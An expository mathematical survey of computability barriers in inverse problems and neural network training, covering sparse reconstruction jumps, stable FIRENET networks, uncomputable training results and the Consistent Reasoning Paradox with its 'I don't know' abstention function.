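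To choose among them, reconstruction methods assume that the image is *sparse*, which means that only a few of its coefficients are nonzero in a suitable description. For natural images, wavelets, which record differences in brightness at several scales, provide such a description. A convenient way to favour sparse solutions is to keep the sum of absolute values ‖x‖₁ = |x₁| + … + |x_N| small. With ‖·‖₂ for ordinary Euclidean length, the standard formulations are:

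- basis pursuit: minimise ‖x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ δ;
- LASSO: minimise ‖Ax − y‖₂² + λ‖x‖₁;
- square-root LASSO: minimise ‖Ax − y‖₂ + λ‖x‖₁.

The number δ is the allowance for noise, and λ sets how strongly the method favours sparse solutions. If A has the single row (a₁, a₂), y is 1 and δ is 0, basis pursuit has the same solutions as the linear program above. With a small positive δ, the solutions are multiplied by 1 − δ, and the jump remains.

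Computing time can grow near such a jump even in a LASSO problem with only two unknowns. Bastounis and colleagues ran MATLAB's LASSO solver on one with the strictest tolerance and a practically unlimited number of iterations. When the two columns of A differed by an amount of order 2⁻¹⁵, the solver took 23 minutes to find the solution. When the difference was of order 2⁻²⁰, it had returned nothing after 12 hours. With its default settings, the solver took under a hundredth of a second in both cases but returned an answer with an error of 1.17.

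### Training data that do not determine the network

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, extend this to neural networks that map measurements to images. The training data come from a matrix A and a finite set S of measurement vectors. For every precision level n, the training algorithm can request approximations of A and of each vector in S that are accurate to within 2⁻ⁿ, together with a nearly optimal solution for those approximations. A network that solves the optimisation problem exactly for every vector in S always exists, because S is finite and a network can fit any finite set of points exactly.

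For each of the three formulations above and any whole numbers K > 2 and L, Colbrook and colleagues construct a well-conditioned class of problems with the following properties.

- No training algorithm always produces a network with K correct digits on S, and no randomised algorithm does so with a guaranteed probability above ½.
- Some algorithm always produces a network with K − 1 correct digits, but no fixed amount of training data is enough. Take any randomised algorithm, any data limit M and any probability p below (N − m)/(N + 1 − m). For some training set, the algorithm either misses K − 1 digits or uses more than M data with a probability above p.
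- Some algorithm always produces a network with K − 2 correct digits from only L training data.

With a single measurement, the bound on p is (N − 1)/N, which is the probability that a random guess among N tied endpoints is wrong. For an image with a million pixels and 150,000 measurements, the bound exceeds 0.99999.

The failure occurs on the measurements in the training set itself, so it is not a failure to generalise to new images. Because the set S is finite, an algorithm that needs arbitrarily many data needs ever more precise copies of the same examples. Even the supplied solutions can be misleading. If the true matrix is (½, ½ − 2⁻⁵⁰), its copy at level 20 may be (½ − 2⁻²¹, ½), and the solution supplied with that copy lies near the wrong end.

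Colbrook and colleagues illustrate the first barrier with two kinds of network, trained on 8,000 samples with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements. For the class with K = 3, the errors were 0.0030 and 0.0026, so both networks reached two digits of accuracy but not three. Increasing the precision of the data from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻³⁰ did not change these errors. Ordinary training therefore stopped at the accuracy the theorem predicts, though an experiment on two kinds of network cannot confirm a statement about all algorithms.

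### The barrier under a weaker notion of computability

In their paper on inverse problems, Boche and colleagues prove a similar limit for functions that need only be computable in the Banach-Mazur sense, which does not require a single program to handle all inputs. They consider matrices and measurements of bounded size. For basis pursuit with a noise allowance between 0 and ¼, no such function is always closer than ¼ to a chosen solution. For square-root LASSO with a rational λ below 5/4, the corresponding distance is ⅛. They also construct a class of well-conditioned problems, shared by both formulations for λ below 1, on which every such function has errors of at least 1/10 or arbitrarily close to 1/10.

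Their proof combines the tie with the numbers xₚ that ruled out a zero test, where xₚ is zero exactly when program p never halts. It assigns each program p a one-row matrix whose entries are equal, except that the first is larger by xₚ. These matrices form a computable sequence because the numbers xₚ do. The solution chosen for the tied matrix must be far from at least one of the ends, and we can arrange for this to be the end that a larger first entry selects. A sufficiently accurate solver would then give clearly different outputs for programs that halt and programs that don't, so its sequence of outputs would solve the halting problem.

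This result and the theorem for training algorithms overlap, but neither includes the other. Boche and colleagues require the solver to approximate one fixed solution for each input, whereas Colbrook and colleagues accept any optimal point, even if it changes with how the input is represented. As with the approximate test for zero, a program may be able to meet the weaker requirement even when no computable function can meet the stronger one. The Banach-Mazur result also does not cover randomised algorithms, and it is specific to digital computation. It does not hold for an idealised machine that receives and handles real numbers exactly.

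### Networks that an algorithm can compute

Colbrook and colleagues also give a condition under which an algorithm can construct an accurate and stable network. A network is stable if a small change in the measurements causes only a small change in the image. Suppose a network recovers two images x and x′ to within ε, although their measurements differ by less than ε. Its two outputs are then at least ‖x − x′‖₂ − 2ε apart. If x and x′ are very different, a tiny change in the measurements switches the output from one image to the other, so no network can be both accurate and stable on such a pair.

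The condition, a *robust null space property*, excludes these pairs among sparse images. In its basic form, it requires that for every vector v and every set I of at most s positions,

‖v_I‖₂ ≤ (ρ/√s) ‖v_J‖₁ + τ‖Av‖₂.

Here v_I and v_J are the parts of v inside and outside I, ρ is a constant below 1, and τ is a positive constant. The condition means that if the device's measurement of v is close to zero, v cannot be concentrated in a few positions. The tied matrix (½, ½) violates the condition because it maps v = (1, −1) to zero, so for s = 1 the inequality would become 1 ≤ ρ. A matrix with nearly tied entries also violates it if the gap between them is smaller than (1 − ρ)/τ. The condition therefore plays the same role as a guaranteed gap between two classes in classification.

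Colbrook and colleagues use a weighted version that treats each wavelet scale separately. Their algorithm takes the matrix A, the constants and the sparsity levels as inputs and returns a *FIRENET* (fast iterative restarted network), without needing example images. The network's layers carry out an iterative method for square-root LASSO that restarts at intervals to converge faster. Let δ bound the noise plus the distance of the true image from an exactly sparse one. With a number of layers proportional to n, the network's error is at most a constant times the sum δ + e⁻ⁿ. Doubling the number of layers squares the second term, for example from 0.01 to 0.0001, but does not change the first.

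A FIRENET recovers the original image up to an error of order δ. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns solving an optimisation problem to arbitrary precision. For Fourier measurements, which MRI uses, Colbrook and colleagues prove that a suitable random choice of frequencies satisfies the condition with high probability. Their result requires the number of measurements to be at least proportional to the number of significant wavelet coefficients times a logarithmic factor.

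The researchers compared a FIRENET with AUTOMAP, an existing network for MRI reconstruction, on the same image and sampling pattern. They searched for the small disturbances of the measurements that would do the most damage. Such disturbances completely deformed AUTOMAP's image. Disturbances at least as large caused errors of only about their own size in the FIRENET's image, even though the researchers tuned the search against it much more carefully. Adding a 25-layer FIRENET after AUTOMAP also repaired AUTOMAP's output. The searches used one kind of attack, so the theorem is stronger evidence for stability.

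Stability alone is easy to achieve, because a network that always returns a black image is perfectly stable. Colbrook and colleagues trained two copies of a standard network, the U-net, on pictures of ellipses. The copy trained on noisy measurements was stable but almost entirely erased a small line of text added to a test image. The copy trained without noise showed the text but was unstable. The FIRENET kept the text and was stable. The theory covers this advantage only for images that are approximately sparse in wavelets.

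The erased text has a simple mathematical analogue. Suppose two training images have the same measurements, and training penalises both errors and sensitivity to disturbances. The best network under this rule returns the average of the two images, like the midpoint in the linear program, so its error on each is half the distance between them.

### How closely scanner data resemble the constructed inputs

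The inputs in the impossibility proofs do not resemble scanner data. Boche and colleagues use matrices with one row of nearly equal entries and embed them in larger ones. They also require one algorithm to work for all matrices of a given size, and they note that an algorithm for a single fixed matrix may still exist. In the linear program, if a₁ and a₂ are fixed and only the right side b varies, a programmer who knows that a₁ is larger can write a program that returns (b/a₁, 0). The makers of an MRI scanner likewise know its sampling pattern in advance.

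Random matrices can also produce near-ties. If we draw N numbers uniformly from an interval of length 1, the two largest differ by 1/(N + 1) on average, so close competitors become common as N grows. Bastounis and colleagues tested basis pursuit and LASSO solvers on random one-row matrices, with 1,200 trials per setting. For uniformly distributed entries, they state that the chance of a correct answer from one of the solvers, spgl1, tends to zero as N grows, though they leave the proof to later work. For normal and exponential distributions, the success rate falls at first but eventually recovers, because the solution shrinks towards zero and an answer near zero becomes correct. These tests show that near-ties can arise without an adversary, although they use one measurement for many unknowns, which no scanner does.

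A theorem in the same paper covers a case closer to practice: basis pursuit with a noise allowance δ, for matrices that satisfy the robust null space property and measurements of sparse objects. The breakdown epsilon lies between δ/2 and 16τδ/(1 − ρ), so the condition makes the jumps small but does not remove them. An extra error proportional to δ matters little, since the minimiser typically differs from the true image by an amount of that order. However, the guarantee is loose, because the upper limit is at least 240δ for the constants that the theorem covers.

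This makes it doubtful that the impossibility theorems explain the instability of networks such as AUTOMAP. For the same image and sampling pattern, an algorithm did find a network that withstood the attacks, so the cause must lie in how AUTOMAP was designed or trained. Boche and colleagues write that the computability barrier may have no connection with today's instabilities. They also allow that an entirely new approach to inverse problems could avoid the barrier, though they think this highly unlikely. In *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), tomography researchers interpret the theory as giving conditions under which an algorithm can compute a reconstruction network and conditions under which none can.

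Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, involved solving particular instances of an undecidable problem. It relied on more than fifty thousand linear programs with inexact inputs, and Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide all problems of this kind. In the instances that arose, some candidate solution met the required bound by a large enough margin that approximations could confirm it did.

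Later work has extended both the negative and the positive results. In *On Smale’s 9th problem, generalised hardness of approximation*, Bastounis calls barriers of this kind "generalised hardness of approximation". The older term, hardness of approximation, refers to discrete problems that become intractable below a certain error level. On the positive side, Colbrook presents WARPd, an iterative method for inverse problems, in *On the Barriers of Deep Learning, Approximate Sharpness, and Smale’s 18th Problem*. Under suitable conditions, the method's error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) concerns network weights rather than reconstructed images. It proves that, for one small architecture, no algorithm can always approximate the weights that minimise the training loss. This does not rule out computing a good network by other means, because very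 different weights can produce nearly the same function.

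## Training: when a correct network exists but no algorithm finds it

Type 2 failure concerns tasks that some network solves perfectly, so the only question is whether training can find such a network. Boche and colleagues study a setting that could hardly favour the training algorithm more. A hidden network with computable weights produces the data, without noise, and the algorithm knows the hidden network's architecture. From n inputs and the hidden network's outputs for them, it computes weights and biases for the same architecture. (Below, "weights" includes the biases.)

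Their Theorem 3.7 fixes the architecture, a number n of inputs and a distance ε. They claim that for every computable training algorithm there is a hidden network such that, whichever n inputs we choose, the returned weights are more than ε away from those of every network that computes the hidden function. It follows that the returned network does not compute the hidden function exactly (Corollary 3.9), because if it did, its own weights would be among the correct ones, at distance zero.

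The assumptions are weak. The first hidden layer needs at least three units. The activation must be computable and have a bounded slope, and its graph must not be a straight line. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all meet these conditions. The inputs must come from a bounded region that contains a small ball, and the algorithm need only be Banach-Mazur computable. As with every Type 2 failure, the hidden network can depend on the algorithm.

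### Similar functions with very different weights

Different weights can produce the same function. Swapping two units in a layer leaves the function unchanged, as does doubling the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU unit while halving its outgoing weights. The theorem allows for this by comparing the returned weights with every correct set. But two functions can also be nearly equal even when all the sets of weights that produce one are far from all those that produce the other.

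Take the architecture 1, 3, 1 with ReLU, inputs between −1 and 1, and the function

gₖ(x) = 2ᵏ · [ReLU(x + w) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − w)], with w = 4⁻ᵏ.

The function gₖ is zero except for a narrow spike around x = 0, which rises with slope 2ᵏ to a height of 2⁻ᵏ and falls again. As k grows, gₖ approaches the zero function, but the sides of the spike become steeper. If no weight in a network with this architecture exceeds M in magnitude, each of the three units contributes at most M² to the slope. Any network that computes gₖ must therefore have a weight of magnitude at least √(2ᵏ/3). For k = 40, the function never exceeds 10⁻¹², yet some weight must be larger than 600,000 in magnitude.

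Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that such sequences exist for all the activations and architectures covered by Theorem 3.7. They conclude that during training, the loss can be tiny while the weights are still far from the best ones, in which case gradient methods take small steps and converge slowly. Restricting the weights can restore the link between weights and functions. *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks* (2019) proves this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose hidden weight vectors satisfy certain restrictions. If the functions of two such networks differ by at most t, the second function can also be produced by weights within a constant times √t of the first network's weights.

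### Why the algorithm misses the spike

Eight data points are enough to determine gₖ among all functions of this architecture. These functions have at most three kinks, and we can place two inputs on each of the four straight pieces of gₖ, at ±3w, ±2w, ±2w/3 and ±w/3. A training algorithm still fails on these data for large k.

1. Give the algorithm eight copies of the pair (0, 0), which are legitimate data from a network that computes the zero function. After reading finitely many approximations, say the first j of each number, it has determined its weights to within 1. Let M be the largest absolute value among these approximate weights.
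2. Choose k so large that all sixteen numbers in the data set of gₖ are smaller than 2⁻ʲ, and that every network computing gₖ has a weight larger than M + 1 + ε.
3. The data of gₖ then have representations that begin with j zeros. The algorithm returns weights of size at most M + 1, which are more than ε away from every correct set.

The eight points determine the function, so the obstacle is continuity rather than limited data. Even an algorithm that could request the hidden network's output anywhere would fail, because gₖ is within 2⁻ᵏ of zero everywhere. As with the linear program whose solution jumps, the argument uses only the fact that the algorithm reads finitely many approximations, so it is not specific to Turing machines. Random choices do not help either, because if a randomised algorithm always stops, its chance of recovering gₖ can be arbitrarily small. The argument does not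 apply to an idealised machine that reads real numbers exactly, because such a machine could react to any nonzero output, however small.

These steps show that the algorithm fails for one way of choosing the data, whereas Theorem 3.7 is the stronger claim that a single hidden network makes it fail for all choices. The stronger claim holds if the algorithm accepts arbitrary real numbers as data. The data sets of all the functions gₖ lie in one closed and bounded box. On that box, a continuous algorithm returns weights of bounded size, but for large k the correct weights exceed that bound.

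As stated, however, the theorem covers algorithms that only have to handle computable numbers, and it is false for them. Its proof uses one tolerance for all data sets, but continuity on the computable numbers does not guarantee that such a tolerance exists. A program can list intervals of total length at most ½ that contain every computable number between 0 and 1, by placing an interval of length 2⁻⁽ᵖ⁺¹⁾ around the number that program p appears to compute. Finitely many of these intervals never cover all the computable numbers, so the list keeps reaching new stretches. On each new stretch, the program can trace a curve that fills a larger cube in the space of weights. The training algorithm then reads the first coordinate of the first input and returns the point of the curve at that position. Someone who knows the hidden weights can choose this input so that the algorithm returns them exactly.

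This algorithm ignores the hidden network's outputs, so the counterexample affects the theorem's wording more than its message. The conclusion holds if the algorithm must accept all real data, or if we fix the n inputs before choosing the hidden network.

### Fitting the data approximately

A user rarely needs the exact function. An algorithm that returns the zero network for g₄₀ fails in the sense of Theorem 3.7, but its outputs are off by less than 10⁻¹². In Theorem 4.4, Boche and colleagues show that a program can overcome this difficulty on the training data if we accept a small error ε.

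1. List all networks of the given architecture with rational weights. There are infinitely many, but a program can arrange them in a single list.
2. For each network in turn, compute the distance between its output and the correct output at every training input, to within ε/4.
3. Return the first network for which all the computed distances are below ε/2.

The true distances are then below ε. The search always ends because rational weights can be arbitrarily close to the hidden ones, and close weights give close outputs at the training inputs.

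Which network the program finds first can depend on how the data are represented, as with the approximate test for zero. The program therefore does not strictly compute a function of the data, although the theorem is worded that way. Sometimes no computable function of the data returns a network that fits. For example, the architecture 1, 1, 1 computes c · ReLU(ax + b) + e, which is flat on one side of a kink. Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and the outputs change gradually from (0, 0, 1) through (−1, 0, 1) to (−1, 0, 0). This architecture can fit all of these data exactly. For ε = 0.1, the first data set requires a > 0 and the last requires a < 0, while a = 0 gives a constant, which never fits. If a were a computable function of the data, its sign would be a computable classifier that uses both labels on an interval, and no such classifier exists.

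Boche and colleagues acknowledge that their search is useful only for theoretical analysis. Even a network with layers of 1, 3 and 1 neurons has ten parameters, and if each ranges from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.01, there are about 10³³ networks to try. At a billion networks per second, that would take more than 10¹⁶ years. Boche and colleagues leave open whether a practical algorithm can offer a similar guarantee.

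They also note that the guarantee covers only the training inputs, where a table of the stored answers would do just as well. In Theorem 4.5 they extend it to the surroundings of these inputs, for hidden networks whose weights do not exceed a known bound A. Such a bound excludes the spikes gₖ for large k. If the activation has a bounded slope, a network with L layers and weights of size at most A has a slope of at most C · Aᴸ, where C depends on the architecture and the activation. (The proof in the paper omits the exponent L, which changes the formula but not the argument.) If the returned network has weights of size at most B and fits the data to within ε/2, its outputs are within ε of the correct ones at every point closer to a training input than

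r = ε / (2C · (Aᴸ + Bᴸ)).

If the balls of radius r around the training inputs cover the whole domain, the guarantee holds everywhere, but this can require a lot of data. For the architecture 1, 3, 1 with weights of at most 10, the slope is at most 3 · 10² = 300. With ε = 0.1, the radius is 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, so covering the interval from −1 to 1 takes 12,000 evenly spaced inputs. This count grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates. Guarantees in learning theory are usually weaker, requiring only a small average error with high probability.

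Both theorems assume that some network of the given architecture produced the data. If none comes within ε of the data, the search never ends. Boche and colleagues therefore note that for data not produced this way, one must first confirm that the architecture can fit them well enough.

### Minimising the training loss

Training on arbitrary data usually means searching for weights with the smallest possible loss, but no program can guarantee a loss close to that minimum on every data set. Suppose the data are the pairs (0, 0) and (0, 1), which give conflicting outputs for the same input. The best prediction is ½, with a mean squared error of ¼. A program given these data reads finitely many approximations of them and returns a network with some finite slope. If the second input is actually a tiny positive number, a steep enough network fits both pairs exactly. But the approximations the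 program reads can be the same in both cases, so it returns nearly the same network, with an error of about ¼ where 0 is possible. If the weights have a known bound, a program can find a nearly optimal ReLU network by checking a fine grid of weights.

The result on training in *Computability of Optimizers* concerns the distance to the best weights, and in its example the weights stay bounded. The network has three inputs and three ReLU units without biases, and its output is the sum of the three units. For a small positive number t, the units have the weight vectors

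(1, 1, t/2), (−1, 1, t/3) and (0, −2, t/6).

A second network has the same vectors with all signs reversed. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the two networks' outputs differ by the dot product of the input with the sum of the three vectors, which is only t · x₃. For each network, the paper gives 14 data points that determine its weights up to the order of the units. As t shrinks to zero, the two data sets approach each other, but the two sets of weights do not.

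Under the best pairing of the two networks' units, the absolute differences between their weights add up to about 6. A program that reads approximations of the data therefore cannot guarantee a total error in the weights below 3. (The paper gives 8 for the distance and 4 for the bound, but pairing the vectors that begin (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, −2) with those that begin (0, 2), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) gives 6.) The wrong network still fits the data closely, because its squared errors on the 14 points add up to about 626t², or 0.0006 for t = 0.001.

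So the theorem matters mainly to someone who uses the weights themselves. The paper mentions layer-wise relevance propagation, which explains a network's output by tracing it back through the weights. The paper also concludes that even when an iterative method converges to the best weights on every data set, no program can always detect when the method has come within a given distance of them, because stopping there would give the approximation that the theorem rules out.

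### Stable networks that a fixed architecture cannot contain

Image classifiers often change their answer when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) construct classification problems for which a network can be accurate and stable, but no network of a size fixed in advance is both.

In one example, inputs have two coordinates, and the correct label depends only on the first. The labels 0 and 1 alternate in vertical stripes that become thinner towards the left edge. Each data point lies well inside its stripe. Its second coordinate, x₂, is 0 if its label is 0 and a tiny positive number δ if its label is 1. A small network can therefore label all the data correctly by computing x₂/δ. But lowering x₂ by δ at a point with label 1 changes the network's answer to 0, while the correct label is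 still 1.

Other networks of the same size do no better. Suppose we take 1,000 points, one in each of 1,000 neighbouring stripes, and set each point's second coordinate to 0. The points now lie on a line and their labels alternate. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 10 units has at most 11 straight pieces along this line, so its output crosses ½ at most 11 times. It therefore misclassifies at least 494 points. If it classified the original points correctly, all these errors come from changes of size δ. A network with enough units to follow the stripes can be correct and stable, but the number of units it needs grows with the number of stripes.

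The theorem generalises this to random data and to any ReLU architecture with at least one hidden layer. A single, arbitrarily small disturbance fools the network on at least q data points at once. Better training does not help while the architecture stays fixed, because the theorem applies to every network of that size, however we find it. In this respect, the theorem limits what networks of a given size can express rather than what algorithms can do.

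However, the theorem requires a large amount of data relative to the size of the network. With N₁, N₂, … units in the hidden layers, the number of data points must be at least a constant times (q · (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…) to the power 3/2. For three hidden layers of 100 units each, this is about a billion times the constant, even for q = 1. For deep networks, the required number soon exceeds the size of any realistic data set, so the theorem does not show that their instability is unavoidable. The theorem's mechanism is still a plausible cause, since Bastounis and colleagues cite experiments in which networks learn features that predict the label well but are easy to disturb.

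In a second theorem in the same paper, Bastounis and colleagues prove that no randomised algorithm can compute the outputs of a nearly optimal network on its own training data, to within an error slightly below ¼, with a guaranteed probability above ½. If δ is positive, some network of the fixed architecture fits every label. If δ is zero and there are enough points, none does, and the best network has clearly different outputs on some of them. A program that reads approximations cannot distinguish a tiny δ from zero. Unlike the result about distant weights, this theorem concerns what the network computes. Bastounis and colleagues also point out that it applies to every optimisation method, so it does not depend on the local minima in which gradient methods can get stuck.

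### Uncomputable and merely slow

Training can also be hard for reasons unrelated to real numbers. Boche and colleagues trace this line of research to the 1990s, when Blum and Rivest proved that training a network with only three nodes is NP-complete. The task is to decide whether any weights make the network reproduce a given list of examples. If such weights exist, they are quick to check. But a fast general method for finding them would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as scheduling and route planning, that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

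An NP-complete problem is still computable. Each node in Blum and Rivest's network outputs one of only two values, so for n examples it has at most 2ⁿ possible patterns of outputs, and a program can go through all the combinations. This always gives the right answer, though for a few hundred examples it would take longer than the age of the universe. The task in Theorem 3.7 cannot be computed even with unlimited time, so a proof that every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm would not affect that theorem. Accepting an error of ε makes the task computable, but the search behind Theorem 4.4 still has to try networks one after another.

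## The "I don't know" function and consistent reasoning

A system that cannot answer every question correctly can still avoid errors by declining to answer some of them. Declining every time would make it useless, so what matters is which questions a never-wrong system can answer. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, study this for questions in basic arithmetic. Their main result, the Consistent Reasoning Paradox, has five parts. In plain words:

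1. For some collections of problems, there is a system that is always right, provided that each problem comes in one fixed wording.
2. A system that always answers, and accepts every wording of the same problems, gives infinitely many wrong answers.
3. No checking program can reliably detect these wrong answers, even if it uses random numbers.
4. A system can give a correct answer that nobody can prove correct.
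5. A system that may say "I don't know" after a time limit can accept every wording and never be wrong.

Hansen presented the argument under the same title at a workshop in April 2024, and the preprint followed in August. In May 2025, the dblp bibliography still listed Bastounis and colleagues' work only as a preprint. No one seems to have published a detailed critique of it.

### Questions in which programs describe the numbers

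Consistent reasoning ordinarily means giving the same answer when a question is reworded. If John is 178 cm tall and Lisa is 179 cm tall, Lisa is taller, whichever of them the question mentions first. The theorem concerns one kind of rewording, in which a program can replace a number. Instead of "a₁ = ½", the question may contain any program that, given n, returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of ½. Two sentences are *equivalent* if their programs describe the same numbers.

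The system receives the text of these programs and can analyse it. For example, it might detect that a program returns ½ for every n. The earlier impossibility proofs for linear programs don't cover this case because they assume that an algorithm reads only finitely many approximations.

Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the problem with a patient who receives two chemotherapy treatments, with dose rates a₁ and a₂, for durations x₁ and x₂. The durations must deliver a required total dose in the shortest total time. This is the linear program whose solution jumps when a₁ = a₂. In the theorem, the required dose is 0.2, both rates are fractions, and the larger rate is always ½. The solution is therefore (0.4, 0) if a₁ is larger, (0, 0.4) if a₂ is larger, and any point on the segment joining these two points if the rates are equal. An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.1 of a solution,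 so no single answer is correct both when a₁ is larger and when a₂ is larger. Infinitely many sentences describe the single problem in which the rates are equal.

A system *reasons consistently* if it always stops and, whenever it is correct on one sentence, it is correct on every equivalent sentence. If it is allowed to abstain, it may also say "I don't know" on some of the equivalent sentences. Theorem 2.1 then makes the five parts exact:

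- **I.** Take any family of sentences with exactly one description of each problem. Some system is correct on the whole family, and on every other sentence it is either correct or runs forever.
- **II.** Every system without the option to abstain fails on infinitely many sentences, by giving a wrong answer or by never stopping. If it always stops with an answer that would be correct for some problem in the class, all its failures are plausible but wrong answers, which the paper calls hallucinations.
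- **III.** Suppose a system always stops with an answer that is close enough to a solution of some problem in the class. No checker that always stops can determine for every sentence whether this answer is correct, even with access to a true solution. No randomised checker is right with probability above ½ on every sentence. If a randomised checker has access to a true solution and always stops, it cannot guarantee any fixed probability above ½.
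- **IV.** For some family with one description of each problem, a system is correct on the whole family, yet for one sentence the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute that its answer is correct.
- **V.** Some consistently reasoning, never-wrong system with a time limit answers every sentence that has a single solution, once the limit is long enough, and abstains on every description of the tie. No never-wrong system without a time limit abstains on exactly the same sentences.

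The theorem also covers basis pursuit and LASSO for suitable values of the noise allowance δ and the weight λ. Values below 0.1 work. (The supplement instead requires them to lie above 0.1 and at most at 0.2, which must be a slip, because at 0.2 the correct answer is zero for every problem with a rate of ½ as its larger entry.)

### A system that memorises one sentence

The family in part I contains exactly one description of the tie, so the programmer of the always-correct system stores that description with the answer (0.4, 0), which is correct for a tie. For any other description, the system requests better and better approximations of a₁ and a₂ until it can tell which is larger, then returns the corresponding end. It runs forever on descriptions of the tie from outside the family.

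This system already handles every wording of every problem except the tie, so the difference between handling one wording and handling all of them arises only for the tie. A program can store one description of the tie, or any finite number, but it cannot recognise every possible description.

### A question built to defeat a given system

Let S be a system that always answers. We can write a question Q that S gets wrong. In Q, a program P supplies the two rates. P contains a copy of S and can use a standard programming technique to reproduce the full text of Q, including P's own text. When someone requests the rates to within 2⁻ⁿ, P does the following.

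1. It simulates S on the question Q for n steps.
2. If S has not answered by then, P returns ½ for both rates.
3. If S answered at some step t, with t at most n, P checks whether the answer is within 0.1 of (0, 0.4). If it is, P returns a₁ = ½ and a₂ = ½ − 4⁻ᵗ. Otherwise it returns a₁ = ½ − 4⁻ᵗ and a₂ = ½.

The early replies of ½ are valid approximations, because 4⁻ᵗ is smaller than 2⁻ⁿ for every n below t. So P describes two definite numbers, and S is wrong about them. The only solution is (0.4, 0) if S chose the end (0, 0.4), and (0, 0.4) if S chose anything else. Analysing the code of P does not help S, because P simulates that analysis and reacts to its result. Bastounis and colleagues obtain the self-reference from a numbered list of all programs, each of which runs on its own number, as in the diagonal argument for the halting problem.

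The system of part I would avoid this mistake because it would keep requesting approximations and find the right end at n = 2t + 2. S fails because it stops too early, but it cannot just wait until one rate is clearly larger. It would then never answer Q, P would return ½ forever, and Q would describe a tie.

The question is not much longer than the system, since most of its text is a copy of S. In the programming language MATLAB, the rest takes at most 3,300 characters. To get N different questions that S answers wrongly, we vary the number of unknowns in the linear program, which adds only the digits needed to write that number:

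length of question ≤ length of the system's code + 3,300 + log N.

For a trillion questions, the logarithm is 12, so 3,312 extra characters are enough. (One passage in the paper has 3,012, apparently a misprint.) Adding the correct answers to a finite list of such questions does not repair the system, because the result is a new program with a failing question of its own.

A program that could solve the halting problem could also solve this task, because it could find out whether the approximations ever separate the two rates. The converse is false, so the proof does not reduce the halting problem to this task. Any end is acceptable for a tie, so a correct answer need not reveal whether there is one. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can determine which problem a sentence describes, even when it has a true solution. Consistent reasoning is therefore strictly easier than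 recognising equivalent sentences, but it is still impossible for a system that always answers.

### Answering only when the intervals separate

The never-wrong system of part V uses the method of part I with a time limit and without the memorised sentence. For n = 1, 2, 3, … it computes fractions q₁ and q₂ within 2⁻ⁿ of the two rates, so each rate lies in a known interval of length 2 · 2⁻ⁿ. If |q₁ − q₂| exceeds 2 · 2⁻ⁿ, the intervals don't overlap. This determines which rate is larger, and the system returns the corresponding end. If it reaches the time limit first, it returns "I don't know".

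Suppose that a₁ = ½ and a₂ = ½ + 2⁻²⁰, and that the programs for both rates return the exact values every time. The second rate is slightly above the theorem's maximum of ½, but the method works the same way.

- At n = 21, the upper end of the first interval is ½ + 2⁻²¹, and so is the lower end of the second. The intervals touch, so the system continues.
- At n = 22, the first interval ends at ½ + 2⁻²² and the second begins at ½ + 3 · 2⁻²². The system returns (0, 0.4), which is less than a millionth away from the exact solution.

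The system abstains on this question if the limit is 21 rounds and answers if it is 22. With other programs for the same two rates, it may answer in a different round. It needs 23 rounds in the worst case. It may need only one, because the first round allows an error of ½, so the programs may return 0 and 1 + 2⁻²⁰. A system with a limit of 10 rounds may therefore answer one wording of the question and abstain on another. The definition of consistent reasoning permits this, as long as no answer is wrong.

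The limit can also be a number of minutes, as in the paper's description for general readers. A time limit is more practical because a program in the question may take a long time to return even one approximation.

For a tie, both intervals always contain ½, so the system abstains however long the limit is, even when the description is simply "a₁ = ½ and a₂ = ½". We can easily add a rule for such cases, but by part II, every never-wrong system abstains forever on some description of the tie. Storing that description with the answer (0.4, 0) gives a system that answers one more question and is still never wrong, so no never-wrong system is the best possible one.

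### Why the time limit has to come from outside

No program can compute, for every sentence, a number of rounds that is sufficient to separate the rates whenever they differ. If one could, the system would run that many rounds, and if the rates had not separated by then, they would have to be equal. The system could then return (0.4, 0) instead of abstaining. It would always stop and always be correct, which contradicts part II.

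The same argument rules out every system that is never wrong, always stops, has no adjustable limit and abstains only on ties, because we could replace each "I don't know" with (0.4, 0) and again contradict part II. A fixed limit, such as 1,000 rounds for every sentence, is possible, but the system then also abstains on some questions it could have answered with more time. A user who receives "I don't know" cannot tell whether to raise the limit or stop trying.

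### The "I don't know" function and the Sigma-1 class

The *"I don't know" function* of a never-wrong system is 1 for each sentence the system answers once its limit is long enough, and 0 for each sentence on which it abstains under every limit. For the system above, the function is 0 on all descriptions of the tie and 1 on all other sentences.

Bastounis and colleagues ask which functions can arise in this way. A function with values 0 and 1 belongs to the *Sigma-1 class* if some program A, given an input and a number n, returns 0 or 1 so that:

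- if the function's value is 0, A returns 0 for every n;
- if the value is 1, A returns 1 from some n onwards.

The interval method shows that the function above is in the Sigma-1 class, which means that the inputs with value 1 form a semi-decidable set. For each n, the algorithm A returns 1 if the intervals have separated by round n.

Theorem 3.8 in the supplement shows that a function is the "I don't know" function of some never-wrong system with a time limit if and only if it belongs to the Sigma-1 class and some program answers correctly wherever its value is 1. The condition is necessary because we can watch the system and record a 1 as soon as it answers. It is sufficient because a system can run the confirming program A up to the limit, then run the program that answers correctly if A returns 1 and abstain otherwise. Without a time limit, the function must be decidable.

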